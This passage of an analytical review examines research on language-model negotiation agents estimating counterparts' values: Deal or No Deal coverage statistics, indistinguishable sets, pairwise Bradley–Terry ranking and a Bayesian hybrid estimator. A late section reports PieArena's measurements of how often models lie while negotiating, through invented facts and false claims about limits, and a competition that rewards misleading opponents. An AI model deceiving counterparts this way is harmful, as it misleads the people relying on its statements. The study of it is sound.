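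### Whether Opus was really worse

The typical sizes of 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9 are close, and the reduction scores differ by less than one percentage point. Opus crossed off about as many valuations as the other two models, but its eliminations were more often correct.

Opus had lower narrowness than GPT-4o mostly because of these misses. If Opus had matched GPT-4o's coverage and kept its own typical set size, its narrowness would have been 0.33 instead of 0.27, closing about 70% of the gap between them. The same change would close only a little over half of Opus's gap to Sonnet, which also had the smallest sets.

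Hua and colleagues don't test whether the difference in coverage could be due to chance. The significance figures that follow are a rough reconstruction from their published fractions. Each of the 44 games produces two estimates, one from each side, for a total of 88. Sonnet's coverage of 0.9545 corresponds to 84 hits out of 88, and Opus's 0.7954 to 70. Those two figures would also fit 42 and 35 out of 44, but another published figure, 0.9432, is 83 out of 88 and doesn't match any whole number out of 44.

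If two models were equally good, the probability of a gap at least as large as 84 hits against 70 would be 0.0024 by Fisher's exact test. That would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference.

That calculation assumes that all 88 estimates are independent, but they aren't, because the two estimates from each game come from the same conversation. If the agents misunderstand each other, both estimates may well be wrong. The most cautious approach is to count each game once, which means comparing 42 hits with 35. The probability then rises to 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. With this count, plausible values for coverage run from roughly 85 to 99% for Sonnet and 66 to 89% for Opus, so the ranges overlap slightly.

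The correct value is between 0.0024 and 0.049, because the two sides of a game are related but don't always succeed or fail together. An odd number of hits, such as 83, is possible only if one side was right and the other wrong in at least one game.

Opus stands out only in hindsight, and correcting for all three possible pairs of models would raise the cautious p-value from 0.049 to about 0.15. Some of the 44 games may also be duplicates. Lewis and colleagues built their 526 test dialogues from only 252 combinations of objects and values, so the same combination could easily appear twice among the hardest games. However, all three models played the same games, so a game-by-game comparison might give a clearer answer if the individual results were available.

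Opus probably lost the true valuation more often than Sonnet and GPT-4o in this experiment. There is no good evidence of a difference between Sonnet and GPT-4o, which had identical coverage and similar narrowness.

Even if the gap is real, Opus may not have been worse at inference. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself, so its score depends on both how well it interprets its counterpart and how clearly that counterpart expresses itself. If Opus tends to describe its preferences vaguely, an Opus agent will have less information to work with than a Sonnet agent negotiating with Sonnet. Pairing different models, such as Sonnet with Opus, could show whether the misses depend on the listener or the speaker. Hua and colleagues report no such pairings, but they point out that Opus reached the best deals of the three models with the workflow despite its misses, which suggests that inferring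 the exact valuation does not always matter.

### How Sonnet's estimates changed over seven rounds

For Sonnet alone, Hua and colleagues also published the scores after each round of negotiation. The last column below is coverage divided by narrowness.

| Round | Coverage | Narrowness | Reduction | Typical set size when the truth is included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9545 | 0.2381 | 0.5997 | 4.0 |
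| 2 | 0.9318 | 0.3099 | 0.6825 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.7500 | 0.2958 | 0.7397 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.8636 | 0.3079 | 0.7011 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.9318 | 0.3655 | 0.7025 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.9432 | 0.3652 | 0.7033 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.9545 | 0.3766 | 0.7033 | 2.5 |

Sonnet had ruled out 60% of the possible valuations after one round, and six more rounds raised that only to 70%. A rejected offer can't account for that much of the first-round narrowing by itself, because in Alice and Bob's game a rejection strictly excluded just one valuation in nine. The rest must have come from what the agents said to each other, or from Sonnet dropping valuations that were unlikely but still possible.

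Narrowness rose from 0.24 to 0.38 over the seven rounds for two separate reasons, so the rise does not by itself show steady learning. Up to the third round, the candidate sets shrank from about four valuations to two and a half. Sonnet also excluded the counterpart's real values more often, and the number of estimates that included them fell from 84 out of 88 after the first round to 66 after the third.

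From the third round to the seventh, coverage rose 27%, from 0.75 to 0.95, and narrowness also rose 27%. The sets that contained the true valuation barely changed in size, so all of the later improvement came from recovering true valuations that Sonnet had wrongly ruled out.

Hua and colleagues explain the dip in much the same way. They suggest that the agent eliminates some valuations too early, on limited information, and corrects itself when the counterpart's later replies don't fit. The reduction score supports this explanation because it fell from 74% to 70% between the third and fourth rounds, which can happen only if some valuations return to the list. Strict Bayesian updating doesn't allow eliminated valuations to return, but a λ below 1 does, and so does a model that can reverse its earlier conclusions.

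When a game ended before the seventh round, the researchers carried its final scores forward into the later rows. Sonnet's games lasted 4.45 rounds on average, so most of the figures for the sixth and seventh rounds come from negotiations that were already over, and the last few recoveries come from a small number of long games.

Sonnet's list was as likely to include the right candidate at the end of the negotiation as at the start, with coverage of 84 out of 88 both times, but it shrank from about four candidates to two or three. This is progress, because a shorter list with the same coverage is more informative. The timing of a deal could still matter, because an agent that committed itself in the third round would have relied on some of the shortest lists of the negotiation when they were most often wrong.

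## Different valuations that lead to the same best deal

Claude 3 Opus ruled out its counterpart's true values in about one in five estimates, far more often than Sonnet or GPT-4o. Yet when both sides used the negotiation workflow, pairs of Opus agents reached the best deals. In Hua and colleagues' games, the two agents' combined points averaged 12.31 per game for Opus, out of a possible 12.48, compared with 12.18 for GPT-4o and 12.11 for Sonnet.

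### Joint scores with and without the workflow

| Negotiators | Joint score without the workflow | Joint score with the workflow on both sides | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.11 | 12.11 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 7.14 | 12.18 | 5.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5.70 | 12.31 | 6.61 |
| Humans | 6.64 | – | – |

The workflow reversed the ranking of the three models, but the order in the third column means little. Opus beat Sonnet by 0.20 points per game, and a single negotiation that ended without a deal would have lowered a model's average by about a quarter of a point. Opus's near-maximum score still needs explaining, because its estimates were the worst.

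The gains in the last column may not come from the estimates, because the workflow also had agents look for envy-free divisions, which the plain game does not require. Both sides used the workflow, so each agent faced a counterpart that was also looking for a fair split.

That alone could have prevented many breakdowns, which are the most likely reason for the low scores without the workflow. Any envy-free deal is worth at least 10 points to the two players together, so an average as low as 5.70 is unlikely unless many negotiations fail. People, who averaged 6.64, reached agreement in only a little over half of the hardest games. Isolating the value of the estimates would require keeping the instruction to be fair and replacing the agent's beliefs with random ones.

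### When a wrong estimate does no harm

Hua and colleagues offer another explanation for Opus's success: some wrong estimates lead to the right deal. In their first example, two players, here called Carol and Dan, divide one book, one hat and three balls. Carol values the book at 1 point, the hat at 0 and each ball at 3, written as (1, 0, 3). Dan's true valuation is (1, 3, 2).

The best division here is the envy-free one with the highest combined score. Carol needs at least two balls to get her 5 points, so Dan can have one at most. To reach 5 points himself, he needs that ball and the hat. The only remaining item, the book, is worth 1 point to each of them, so the total is the same whoever gets it. There are therefore two best divisions, each worth 12 points in total. Dan gets the hat and a ball in both, but gets the book in only one.

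Suppose Carol wrongly believes that Dan's valuation is (0, 4, 2). She then thinks the book is worthless to him and sees only one best division, in which he gets the hat and a ball. That division is one of the two that are actually best, so her mistake doesn't lead her to a worse deal.

The paper's "indistinguishable set" contains all the valuations that Carol could safely mistake for the truth in this way, along with the truth itself. Write B(c, d) for the set of best divisions when Carol's valuation is c and Dan's is d. An estimate e belongs to the indistinguishable set of the true valuation d if B(c, e) contains at least one division and every division in it also belongs to B(c, d):

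∅ ≠ B(c, e) ⊆ B(c, d)

The set depends on Carol's values as well as Dan's, so the same mistake about Dan could be harmless for her but lead someone else to a worse deal.

Dan could have any of 26 valuations in this game. Working through them by hand shows that four belong to the set. The table lists the five in which a ball is worth 2 points to him.

| Carol's estimate of Dan (book, hat, ball) | What Dan gets in the best division under that estimate | Carol's and Dan's real points | In the set? |
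|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 2), the truth | Hat and ball, or all three kinds | 7 and 5, or 6 and 6 | Yes |
| (0, 4, 2) | Hat and ball | 7 and 5 | Yes |
| (2, 2, 2) | Book, hat and ball | 6 and 6 | Yes |
| (3, 1, 2) | Book, hat and ball | 6 and 6 | Yes |
| (4, 0, 2) | Book and ball, or all three kinds | 6 and 3, or 6 and 6 | No |

The other 21 fail. If Carol thinks a ball is worth 0 or 1 point to Dan, she will want to keep all three, which leaves him at most 4 points by his real valuation. If she thinks a ball is worth 3 points to him, she will conclude that no fair division exists. So Carol has to get the value of a ball exactly right, but her estimates for the book and the hat can be somewhat wrong.

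### Why the relation runs only one way

If the truth and the estimate are swapped, Dan's real valuation is (0, 4, 2) and Carol believes it is (1, 3, 2). The only best division gives Dan the hat and one ball, for a total of 13 points. To Carol, however, two divisions look equally good, and one of them also gives Dan the book. Under that division, she would lose a point and Dan would gain nothing, so the total would fall to 12. The estimate (1, 3, 2) is therefore not in the indistinguishable set of (0, 4, 2), although (0, 4, 2) is in the set of (1, 3, 2). No other wrong estimate is in the set of (0, 4, 2) either.

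The word "indistinguishable" is a little misleading, because Carol could easily tell these two valuations apart by asking Dan whether he wants the book, though she doesn't always need to. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), which studies how to infer goals from behaviour or stated preferences, separates ambiguity, where the available evidence fits several goals equally well, from "ambiguity tolerance", which is how much ambiguity is acceptable given what the estimate is for. If every goal that fits the evidence leads to the same outcome, there is no need to find out which is the true one.

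In some games, a wrong estimate of the counterpart's valuation can still lead to the best deal, but Alice and Bob's game left no room for error. Their best division gives Bob two hats and both balls, and each player gets 6 points. Of Bob's nine possible valuations, only the true one, (1, 2, 1), reliably leads to that division. The closest alternative is (0, 2, 2). If Alice believed that, she might think one hat and both balls were enough for him. She opened with that offer, and he turned it down.

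### The re-scored estimates

Hua and colleagues rescored the models, counting any valuation in the indistinguishable set as correct. Every model's candidate sets now contained at least one correct valuation. The share of candidates that were correct ranged from 54% for Opus, still the lowest, to 60%.

The share of correct candidates is more informative than the perfect coverage, which an agent could get by ruling nothing out. If an agent kept every possibility, 15% of its candidates would be correct in Carol's game (4 out of 26) and 11% in Alice's (1 out of 9). This baseline will be higher in some other games, but the models were probably well above it.

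The narrowness score counts only exact matches. Counting equivalent valuations too raises Opus's share from 27.4% to 54%, so about half of the candidates that would have served Opus well were not the true valuation. Sonnet's share rises from 37.7% to at most 60%, which reduces its lead over Opus from about ten percentage points to at most about six. This supports the idea that many of Opus's mistakes were harmless. It doesn't explain why Opus came first, because Opus still had the worst estimates by the more forgiving standard.

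Harmless mistakes cannot fully explain why all three models did so well. More than 40% of Opus's candidates led to a wrong deal or to none, and an agent cannot tell which ones. Yet the deals reached were worth nearly 99% of the maximum. Some of the wrong deals were presumably only slightly worse than the best, like the one that lost Carol a single point. The negotiation probably corrected many of the others, because a counterpart can refuse an unfair offer.

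Carol can reach a best division without estimating Dan's valuations. Suppose she proposes divisions in order of her own preference, always giving Dan the hat, which is worthless to her. She first offers him the hat, keeping 10 points, and then the hat and the book, keeping 9. These are worth 3 and 4 points to him, so he refuses both. Her third offer is the hat and a ball, which leaves her 7 points and gives him 5. If Dan accepts any fair share, they have reached a best division in three offers. Sonnet's games lasted 4.45 rounds on average, so the agents had time for this sort of trial and error.

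### When an agent wants the most for itself

The indistinguishable set is based on the total, but under the workflow's offer rule, each agent asks for as much as it can get within a possibly fair division. If Carol believes that Dan's valuation is (2, 2, 2), she will give him the book, the hat and a ball, and keep 6 points. The total is still 12, so the estimate counts as correct. But she could have kept 7 points if she had known his true valuation, because Dan would have had a fair share without the book.

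The estimate (3, 1, 2) is worse for her. Carol would think a book and a ball were enough for Dan, and the offer rule gives her no reason to add the hat, since she gets 6 points either way. If she keeps it, her offer is really worth 3 points to him and he will probably refuse. Of the three wrong estimates in the set, only (0, 4, 2) is harmless to an agent whose goal is its own score.

Haggling over a price is the extreme case. If a seller would accept as little as $90 and a buyer would pay up to $120, every price in between produces the same combined surplus of $30. Any estimate of the buyer's limit that leads to a sale therefore yields the same total, but the seller needs the exact limit to maximize their own profit, because they could lose a dollar for every dollar by which they underestimate it.

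When the zone of agreement is narrow, a small error in the estimated total can also prevent a deal. If the buyer's limit is $92, a seller who thinks it is $95 may hold out for $94 and lose the sale. The same $3 error would rarely matter in the wider zone, unless the seller insisted on nearly all of the surplus.

Experiments with current models also suggest that price games and division games reward different things. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could consult a simulated user during the negotiation with agents that had only written instructions. Across eight models, access to the user raised an agent's payout by 35.8% in a simple buying and selling game, but the change in Deal or No Deal was −0.7%, indistinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues point out that gains in games like Deal or No Deal depend on finding trades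 that suit both sides as well as on bargaining hard.

That is a reasonable explanation, but their experiment doesn't test it directly. With a user present, agents made less aggressive opening offers in Deal or No Deal, so we can't tell from the result what harder bargaining would have achieved. These agents also had to ask the user for their side's values, which the other agents had in their instructions.

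### When there are more possible deals

In games with books, hats and balls, a pool of five to seven objects of three kinds can be divided in at most 36 ways, and Carol and Dan's in only 16. Knowing the counterpart's preferences appears to be more valuable when there are more possible deals. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues tested this with conventional negotiating programs in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*. They gave some programs perfect knowledge of the counterpart's preferences and others none, and measured the difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

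| Number of possible deals | Gain from perfect knowledge |
|---|---|
| 27 to 384 | 0.001 |
| 1,600 to 15,625 | 0.022 |
| 188,160 | 0.041 |

The last row comes from a single scenario, and the programs used their knowledge only to choose among offers that were about equally good for themselves. An agent that used this knowledge more ambitiously might gain more. Still, the pattern suggests that Deal or No Deal is poorly suited to showing the benefits of accurate estimation. Programs that conceded slowly gained somewhat more than programs that conceded fast (0.018 against 0.014), which fits the point about agents that want the most for themselves.

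The same experiment suggests that an estimate doesn't have to be exact. Averaged over all scenarios, perfect knowledge was worth 0.0160, and the best program that had to learn the preferences from offers gained 0.0135, about 84% as much. But the worst learning program did slightly worse than those that ignored the counterpart. There is less evidence about narrow agreement zones. Baarslag and colleagues expected knowledge to matter more when the two sides' interests were more opposed, but found only a weak relationship. They suspect that two effects cancel out when interests are more opposed. Acceptable deals are rarer and so harder to find, but they also tend to be closer to efficient already.

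With more issues, an agent has more chances to get one wrong. If it judges each issue correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get three issues all right 73% of the time, but ten issues all right only 35% of the time. A single mistake may make the deal only slightly worse, but a fully efficient deal becomes unlikely. In the simulated multi-issue negotiations of *Mind or Message?*, only 0.7% of the agents' deals were Pareto-efficient. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue and only had to notice this, but 76.6% of the deals missed that outcome. Better estimates might not be enough to fix this, since *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that even agents with fairly accurate beliefs tended to make small adjustments to the first price offered instead of looking for trades.

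Negotiations with more parties are harder still, because a deal that suits everyone can fail if an agent misjudges just one of them. When Konishi and colleagues added evidence from conversation to an estimator that used only offers, its mean squared error fell from 189 to 159. With their full method, all parties reached agreement 62% of the time, the highest rate of any method they tested. Its average error was only slightly lower than that of a method that relied on the language model's estimates, but its accuracy was more even across the parties, which the researchers think probably helped it find deals everyone could accept.

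## Estimating priorities from talk, from offers and from both

A negotiator can often reach a good deal with only a rough idea of the counterpart's values, so much of the later research tries to estimate priorities or approximate weights. Researchers have asked language models for these directly. They have also asked models many small questions and combined the answers with a formula, or used models only to interpret remarks and updated the beliefs with Bayes' rule.

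### Asking the model outright

Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, gave six models transcripts of people bargaining over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person had a most, a middle and a least important item, worth 5, 4 and 3 points. Each model also received one side's priorities and had to name the other side's most and least important items.

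GPT-4 got the top item right in 79% of cases and the bottom item in 75%, though the same paper elsewhere reports an average of 82.5% on the two questions. With three items, a random guess would get each question right a third of the time. The top and bottom items also determine the full order, so if the first two figures are correct, GPT-4 got the full order right in between 54% and 75% of cases.

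The other models scored lower. GPT-3.5 averaged 64% on the two questions, and two of the four small open models did no better than chance. Flan-T5, a small model that the researchers trained on the task, got 72% on both, not reliably different from GPT-4's results. All these models are long out of date, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

With more dialogue, the models got better at naming the counterpart's priorities but worse at answering questions about their own side's priorities, which were in the prompt from the start. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards recent text. This bias could be a handicap in a negotiation, since an agent has to compare both sets of priorities to find a trade.

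### Inferring weights from a short list of offers

People often say outright what they need, so a transcript can contain the answer almost word for word. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) tested inference from offers alone. Four conventional negotiating programs played each other in five scenarios, such as planning a holiday, with at most 20 rounds per negotiation. A language model then saw one side's offers, with the time remaining at each, and had to estimate that side's weight for every issue and score for every option. The 60 negotiations gave 120 such tasks.

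According to the prompt, early offers show what a party wants, later ones show concessions, and an issue on which the offers seldom change is probably important. For example, if a counterpart asks for Paris every time but moves from a hotel to a hostel to a caravan, it presumably cares more about the destination than the accommodation.

A much older method uses the same idea to score each issue. Whenever the counterpart repeats its demand on an issue from one offer to the next, that issue's score rises by the fraction of time remaining. A repeated demand therefore adds 0.9 when 10% of the time has passed and 0.2 when 80% has. Dividing each issue's score by the sum of all the scores gives its weight.

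Kuru and colleagues compared eight language models with this rule and with a later version that uses blocks of offers. They ranked every possible deal by its estimated value to the counterpart and by its true value, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also measured the typical error in a deal's estimated value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows their results averaged over the five scenarios.

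| Estimator | Rank correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Counting rule, blocks of offers | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

On average, the simple counting rule ranked deals better than any of the language models, although the researchers write that language models generally did better than the older methods. Their summary holds for some scenarios. The rule's lead comes from one scenario, Island, which has eight issues with two options each and strongly opposed interests. There the rule scored 0.90 and the best language model 0.85. Without Island, o4-mini averages slightly higher than the rule, at 0.77 against 0.75.

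Some language models were better at judging how much a deal was worth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest typical error, although its rankings were only middling. An agent choosing between two offers mostly needs the ranking, but one deciding how large a concession to ask for also needs to estimate how much the offers are worth.

The task was fairly easy because the simulated negotiators mostly conceded over time, as described in the prompt, and the models only had to apply a stated rule to a short list of offers. If a counterpart opened with a decoy demand, both the counting rule and the language models would probably get its priorities wrong.

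### Comparing two items at a time

A model that has to produce a whole set of weights at once can easily contradict itself. *GENEGO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an agent that asks a language model only which of two items the counterpart seems to prefer, given the dialogue so far. It combines the answers with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into a ranking. Each item i has a strength sᵢ, and the chance that it wins a comparison with item j is

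P(i beats j) = sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose the model compares each pair of three items 15 times. It picks food over water 10 times, water over firewood 10 times, and food over firewood 12 times. Strengths of 4 for food, 2 for water and 1 for firewood fit these answers exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) = 10/15, 2/(2 + 1) = 10/15 and 4/(4 + 1) = 12/15. The estimated order is food, water, firewood.

The formula also produces a ranking when the model's answers contradict each other. If the model had picked food over firewood only 6 times, its answers would be circular, with food beating water, water beating firewood and firewood beating food. The Bradley–Terry ranking would still be food, water, firewood, because food would have won 16 comparisons, water 15 and firewood 14. But the three strengths would be almost equal, so the agent should put little trust in the order.

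The agent measures that trust with a bootstrap, a statistical method that draws new samples from the existing answers and recalculates the ranking for each one. If the ranking changes often from sample to sample, confidence is low.

The agent recovered the counterpart's exact order of priorities on 82% of turns and its top item on 97%, so most of the mistakes were about the order of the less important items. The order was right 94% of the time when confidence was high and 14% of the time when it was low. For three items, 14% would be slightly worse than a random guess, which is right one time in six.

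These results look better than GPT-4's in 2024, but the negotiations were different and language models had improved a great deal in between, so the comparison is weak evidence that asking in pairs helps. A fairer test would have the same model estimate the same counterparts' priorities with each method. The agent also scored 22.0 points per negotiation, against 19.1 for an agent that relied on a single prompt, but it had the added advantages of a record of past offers and a fixed rule for making concessions.

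### Letting Bayes' rule do the bookkeeping

In experiments by Konishi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 plays six parties who must agree on plans for a sports park: the developer, the federal tourism department, an environmental league, a labour union, the neighbouring cities and the mayor. The plans cover five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party's best deal is worth 100 points to it, and each has a private minimum that it will accept. In each of the 24 rounds, one party proposes a deal and explains it.

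For each counterpart, the estimator considers 86,400 candidate valuations, which combine 120 possible rankings of the five issues with 720 patterns of preference over the options.

It updates its belief in each candidate in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the conversation and turns remarks into simple signals, such as "prefers" or "opposes", each attached to an issue, an option or a comparison between two of them.
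2. A formula calculates how likely each signal would be under each candidate. The chance that a party speaks up for an issue equals that issue's share of the total weight.
3. A second formula does the same for the party's offer. It assumes that the party starts by demanding a lot and gradually settles for less, so it favours candidates under which the offer is worth about as much as expected at that stage.

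Bayes' rule then multiplies the old belief by both likelihoods. Suppose the estimator is considering only two candidate sets of weights for the neighbouring cities, equally likely at first, one giving compensation 50% of the weight and the other 10%. If the cities say that compensation matters, the first candidate becomes five times as likely as the second, and its probability rises from 50% to 83%. If their next offer also fits the first candidate twice as well, the odds become ten to one and the probability rises to 91%.

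The multiplication is correct only if the remark and the offer are independent evidence, and they often aren't. People explain their offers, and in the first step GPT-4.1 is prompted to pay particular attention to their reasons and to infer unstated signals from the pattern of proposals. One demand for high compensation can therefore count twice, which would make the estimator overconfident.

The candidates also can't fit every party, because each ranking comes with one fixed set of weights. The most important issue has the same weight whoever the counterpart is. But the environmental league cares about only two issues, worth up to 55 and 45 points, while the mayor cares about five, worth up to 40, 24, 14, 12 and 10.

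### Errors in the estimates

The researchers compared this hybrid with two simpler estimators. One had GPT-4.1 estimate the counterparts' scores directly, and the other applied Bayes' rule to the offers and ignored the talk. The table shows the average squared error of the developer's estimates for each of its five counterparts. The last column shows the error of an agent that guesses 10 points for every option. It was calculated from the published scores, assuming that all 19 options count equally.

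| Counterpart | Hybrid | Direct | Offers only | Always guessing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 159 | 167 | 112 | 125 |
| Neighbouring cities | 217 | 238 | 232 | 262 |
| Labour union | 120 | 185 | 155 | 175 |
| Tourism department | 99 | 96 | 120 | 115 |
| Environmental league | 201 | 129 | 324 | 269 |
| Average | 159 | 163 | 189 | 189 |

None of the estimators was very accurate. An average squared error of 159 corresponds to a typical error of nearly 13 points per option, while the average option is worth about 10. By this measure, the estimator that used only offers did no better than the constant guess. The hybrid did better than the guess for every party except the mayor.

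Direct estimation was by far the best of the three estimators for the environmental league, perhaps because GPT-4.1 could give an issue no weight at all. The league's name may also have helped, since it makes the party's interests fairly predictable. But direct estimation was the worst of the three for the union, whose name is just as revealing.

### Why similar errors led to different outcomes

The hybrid and direct estimates had nearly the same average error, but the negotiations ended very differently. The researchers ran each version 500 times and counted how often the final deal met all six parties' minimums.

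| Estimator | Full agreement when only the developer estimates | Full agreement when all six parties estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 46% | 62% |
| Direct | 40% | 32% |
| Offers only | 45% | 56% |

Without any explicit estimation, the parties reached full agreement 37% of the time.

The published errors cover only the developer's estimates, which explains part of the puzzle. When only the developer made estimates, the hybrid led direct estimation by just six percentage points, which could be partly luck. The gap grew to 30 points when the other five parties made estimates too, but the researchers don't report how accurate those estimates were. Direct estimation may have worked much worse for the other parties than for the developer.

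The hybrid's errors were only slightly more even than the direct estimator's, ranging from 99 to 217 compared with 96 to 238, although Konishi and colleagues credit more even accuracy with helping the hybrid. The estimator that used only offers had the least even errors, from 112 to 324, yet it still led to far more agreements than direct estimation.

Squared error is also a poor guide to whether an estimate is useful. If the developer overestimates the union's value for every employment option by 10 points, the squared error for each is 100, but the developer still knows which option the union prefers. The older counting rule in the tests by Kuru and colleagues similarly produced the best rankings but mediocre errors. An estimator that uses only offers could estimate the sizes of the valuations no better than a constant guess and still help identify the right deals.

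Only three of the 720 possible sports park deals satisfy all six parties. Working through the published scores shows that all three have a partly water-based site, a balanced approach to ecology and $300 million in compensation for the neighbouring cities. In one of them, the developer gets 54 points and needs 53, the tourism department gets 72 and needs 70, and the environmental league gets 47 and needs 45. Estimates that are typically off by 13 points per option are too inaccurate to identify this deal. The parties presumably found it by trial and error, as Carol could with Dan, and needed the estimates only as a rough guide.

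Consistency may matter more than precision. Bayes' rule carries earlier evidence forward, so one remark seldom changes an estimate completely. When a model writes down new scores each time, the scores may shift from round to round, and if six parties do this, their proposals could easily stop converging. This would explain why direct estimation did worse when more parties used it, but that is a guess, because the researchers don't show how the estimates changed over time.

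The benefit of using talk is less certain than the benefit of using Bayes' rule. Adding remarks to the offers raised the rate of full agreement by one percentage point when only the developer made estimates and by six when everyone did. The six-point gain is only borderline statistically significant. Under a looser standard that allows one party without a veto to be dissatisfied, the offers-only estimator did slightly better than the hybrid, 92% to 89%.

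These results all come from one scenario, the sports park, and one model, GPT-4.1. The scenario belongs to an existing benchmark, which *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games* reran with additional models. That study found the benchmark suitably complex but its comparisons between models ambiguous. The ambiguity matters less here because every method uses the same model, but testing a second scenario would still have been worthwhile.

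### Whether negotiators tell the truth

The hybrid treats what parties say about their preferences as broadly truthful, so a lie would distort its estimates just as it would mislead Alice. Konishi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving less weight to remarks that conflict with a party's offers, but they haven't built or tested such a correction.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models lie when they negotiate. The scenarios came from business-school courses and included a service quote, where only the price was negotiable, and a job offer and a licensing deal, which involved several issues. GPT-5 read each side's private instructions and the transcript, then listed the lies without knowing which models were negotiating. The table gives the number of lies per message for some of the 13 models, most of which were among the strongest available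 at the start of 2026.

| Model | All scenarios | Price only | Several issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

A rate of 0.40 means four lies for every ten messages, although several may be in the same message. Most models lied more when price was the only issue. Zhu and colleagues think this is because claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check. But Gemini 3 Pro lied twice as often when there were several issues.

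The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the eight judge models agreed only weakly about what counted as a lie. The researchers chose GPT-5 as the judge because its counts came closest to those of two human annotators on 96 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.755, compared with 0.64 between the annotators themselves. GPT judges also tended to be harsher on GPT models. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it hardly changed when the researchers excluded cases where a judge rated models from its own family.

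The definition of a lie matters more for estimating priorities than the rates do. The judge counted three kinds of false statement: invented facts, such as a boss who has refused to approve a deal; false claims about one's own alternatives, limits or budget; and false claims about the rules. It did not count opinions, vague remarks or statements of preference. A job candidate who doesn't care about the starting date could therefore call it her top priority and give it up in return for a higher salary without the judge counting her claim as a lie.

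The hybrid relies on those statements. GPT-4.1, which played all six parties in the sports-park negotiations, told about three lies for every ten messages in the scenarios with several issues. This is a reason to doubt its statements, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4.1 misstates its priorities. That rate could be low, because a party that hides what it wants may not get it, or high, because nobody can check its claims.

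### Counterparts that lie or say nothing

Very few tests measure how well language models estimate priorities when the counterpart lies. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) includes a deceptive market, where a judge model preferred the study's own method to a competing one in 94.4% of comparisons. But the judge was choosing the negotiation that went better for the buyer, and a buyer can do well without working out what the seller wants. Some price bargaining experiments use misleading or muted cues, but when price is the only issue, there is no priority order to estimate.

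In the 2026 edition of ANL, a competition for negotiating programs, two agents bargain over several issues and earn points for the deal they reach. They also divide an extra point according to which of them was better at misleading the other about its own preferences. This scoring directly rewards deception about priorities, which none of the language model studies described above does.

Silent parties have had somewhat more attention, since Kuru and colleagues worked only with offers. But their negotiators were programs that could not talk, and a person who chooses to say nothing may also be more careful about what their offers reveal. In the sports-park experiments, the parties always talked, even when the estimator ignored what they said. The hybrid might handle a silent party badly, because its prompt requires GPT-4.1 to report at least one preference signal for everyone in the conversation,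 even a party who has said nothing useful.

A confidence score like the one in *GENEGO* would help with a silent counterpart, because the comparisons would rest on little evidence and the ranking would keep changing. It would help less with a good liar, because the bootstrap measures how consistent the answers are. A counterpart who sticks to one false story would produce very consistent answers, so the agent would be confident in a wrong ranking.

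## Estimating walk-away price, urgency and stance

When two parties haggle over a single price, the main thing worth knowing is the counterpart's walk-away price, because there are no priorities to work out. It may also help to know how much of a hurry the counterpart is in and how tough it means to be. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TERMS-Bench, a price-haggling test in which 13 language models had to estimate all three while they bargained. Twelve were leading models in spring 2026, and the other, GPT-4o-mini, was an older and much weaker model included for comparison.

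### A counterpart with known traits

When two language models negotiate with each other, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake, such as Claude 3 Opus's missed valuations in 2024. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a program as the counterpart. Fixed formulas determine when it accepts, what it offers and when it leaves. GPT-5.2 then writes a message to match the decision but cannot change it.

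The program has three hidden traits: a walk-away price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The evaluators know all three traits and give every model the same 1,800 negotiations, so they can trace differences in the results to the models. Prices run from $0 to $100, and each negotiation lasts at most ten rounds. In a third of the negotiations, no price suits both sides. A deal is possible in the other two thirds, and in half of those the program's urgency is higher than usual.

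The program also comes in six versions, or families, and the model isn't told which one it faces.

| Family | What drives its offers | What its messages convey |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly its hidden traits | Its stance |
| Taciturn | Mostly its hidden traits | Nothing about its stance |
| Expressive | To a large extent, the model's recent concessions | Its stance |
| Strategic | To a large extent, the model's recent concessions | Nothing about its stance |
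| Stochastic | A mixture, with a lot of random noise | Weak hints of its stance |
| Adversarial | Hard bargaining, with an aggressive stance 80% of the time | Constant pressure |

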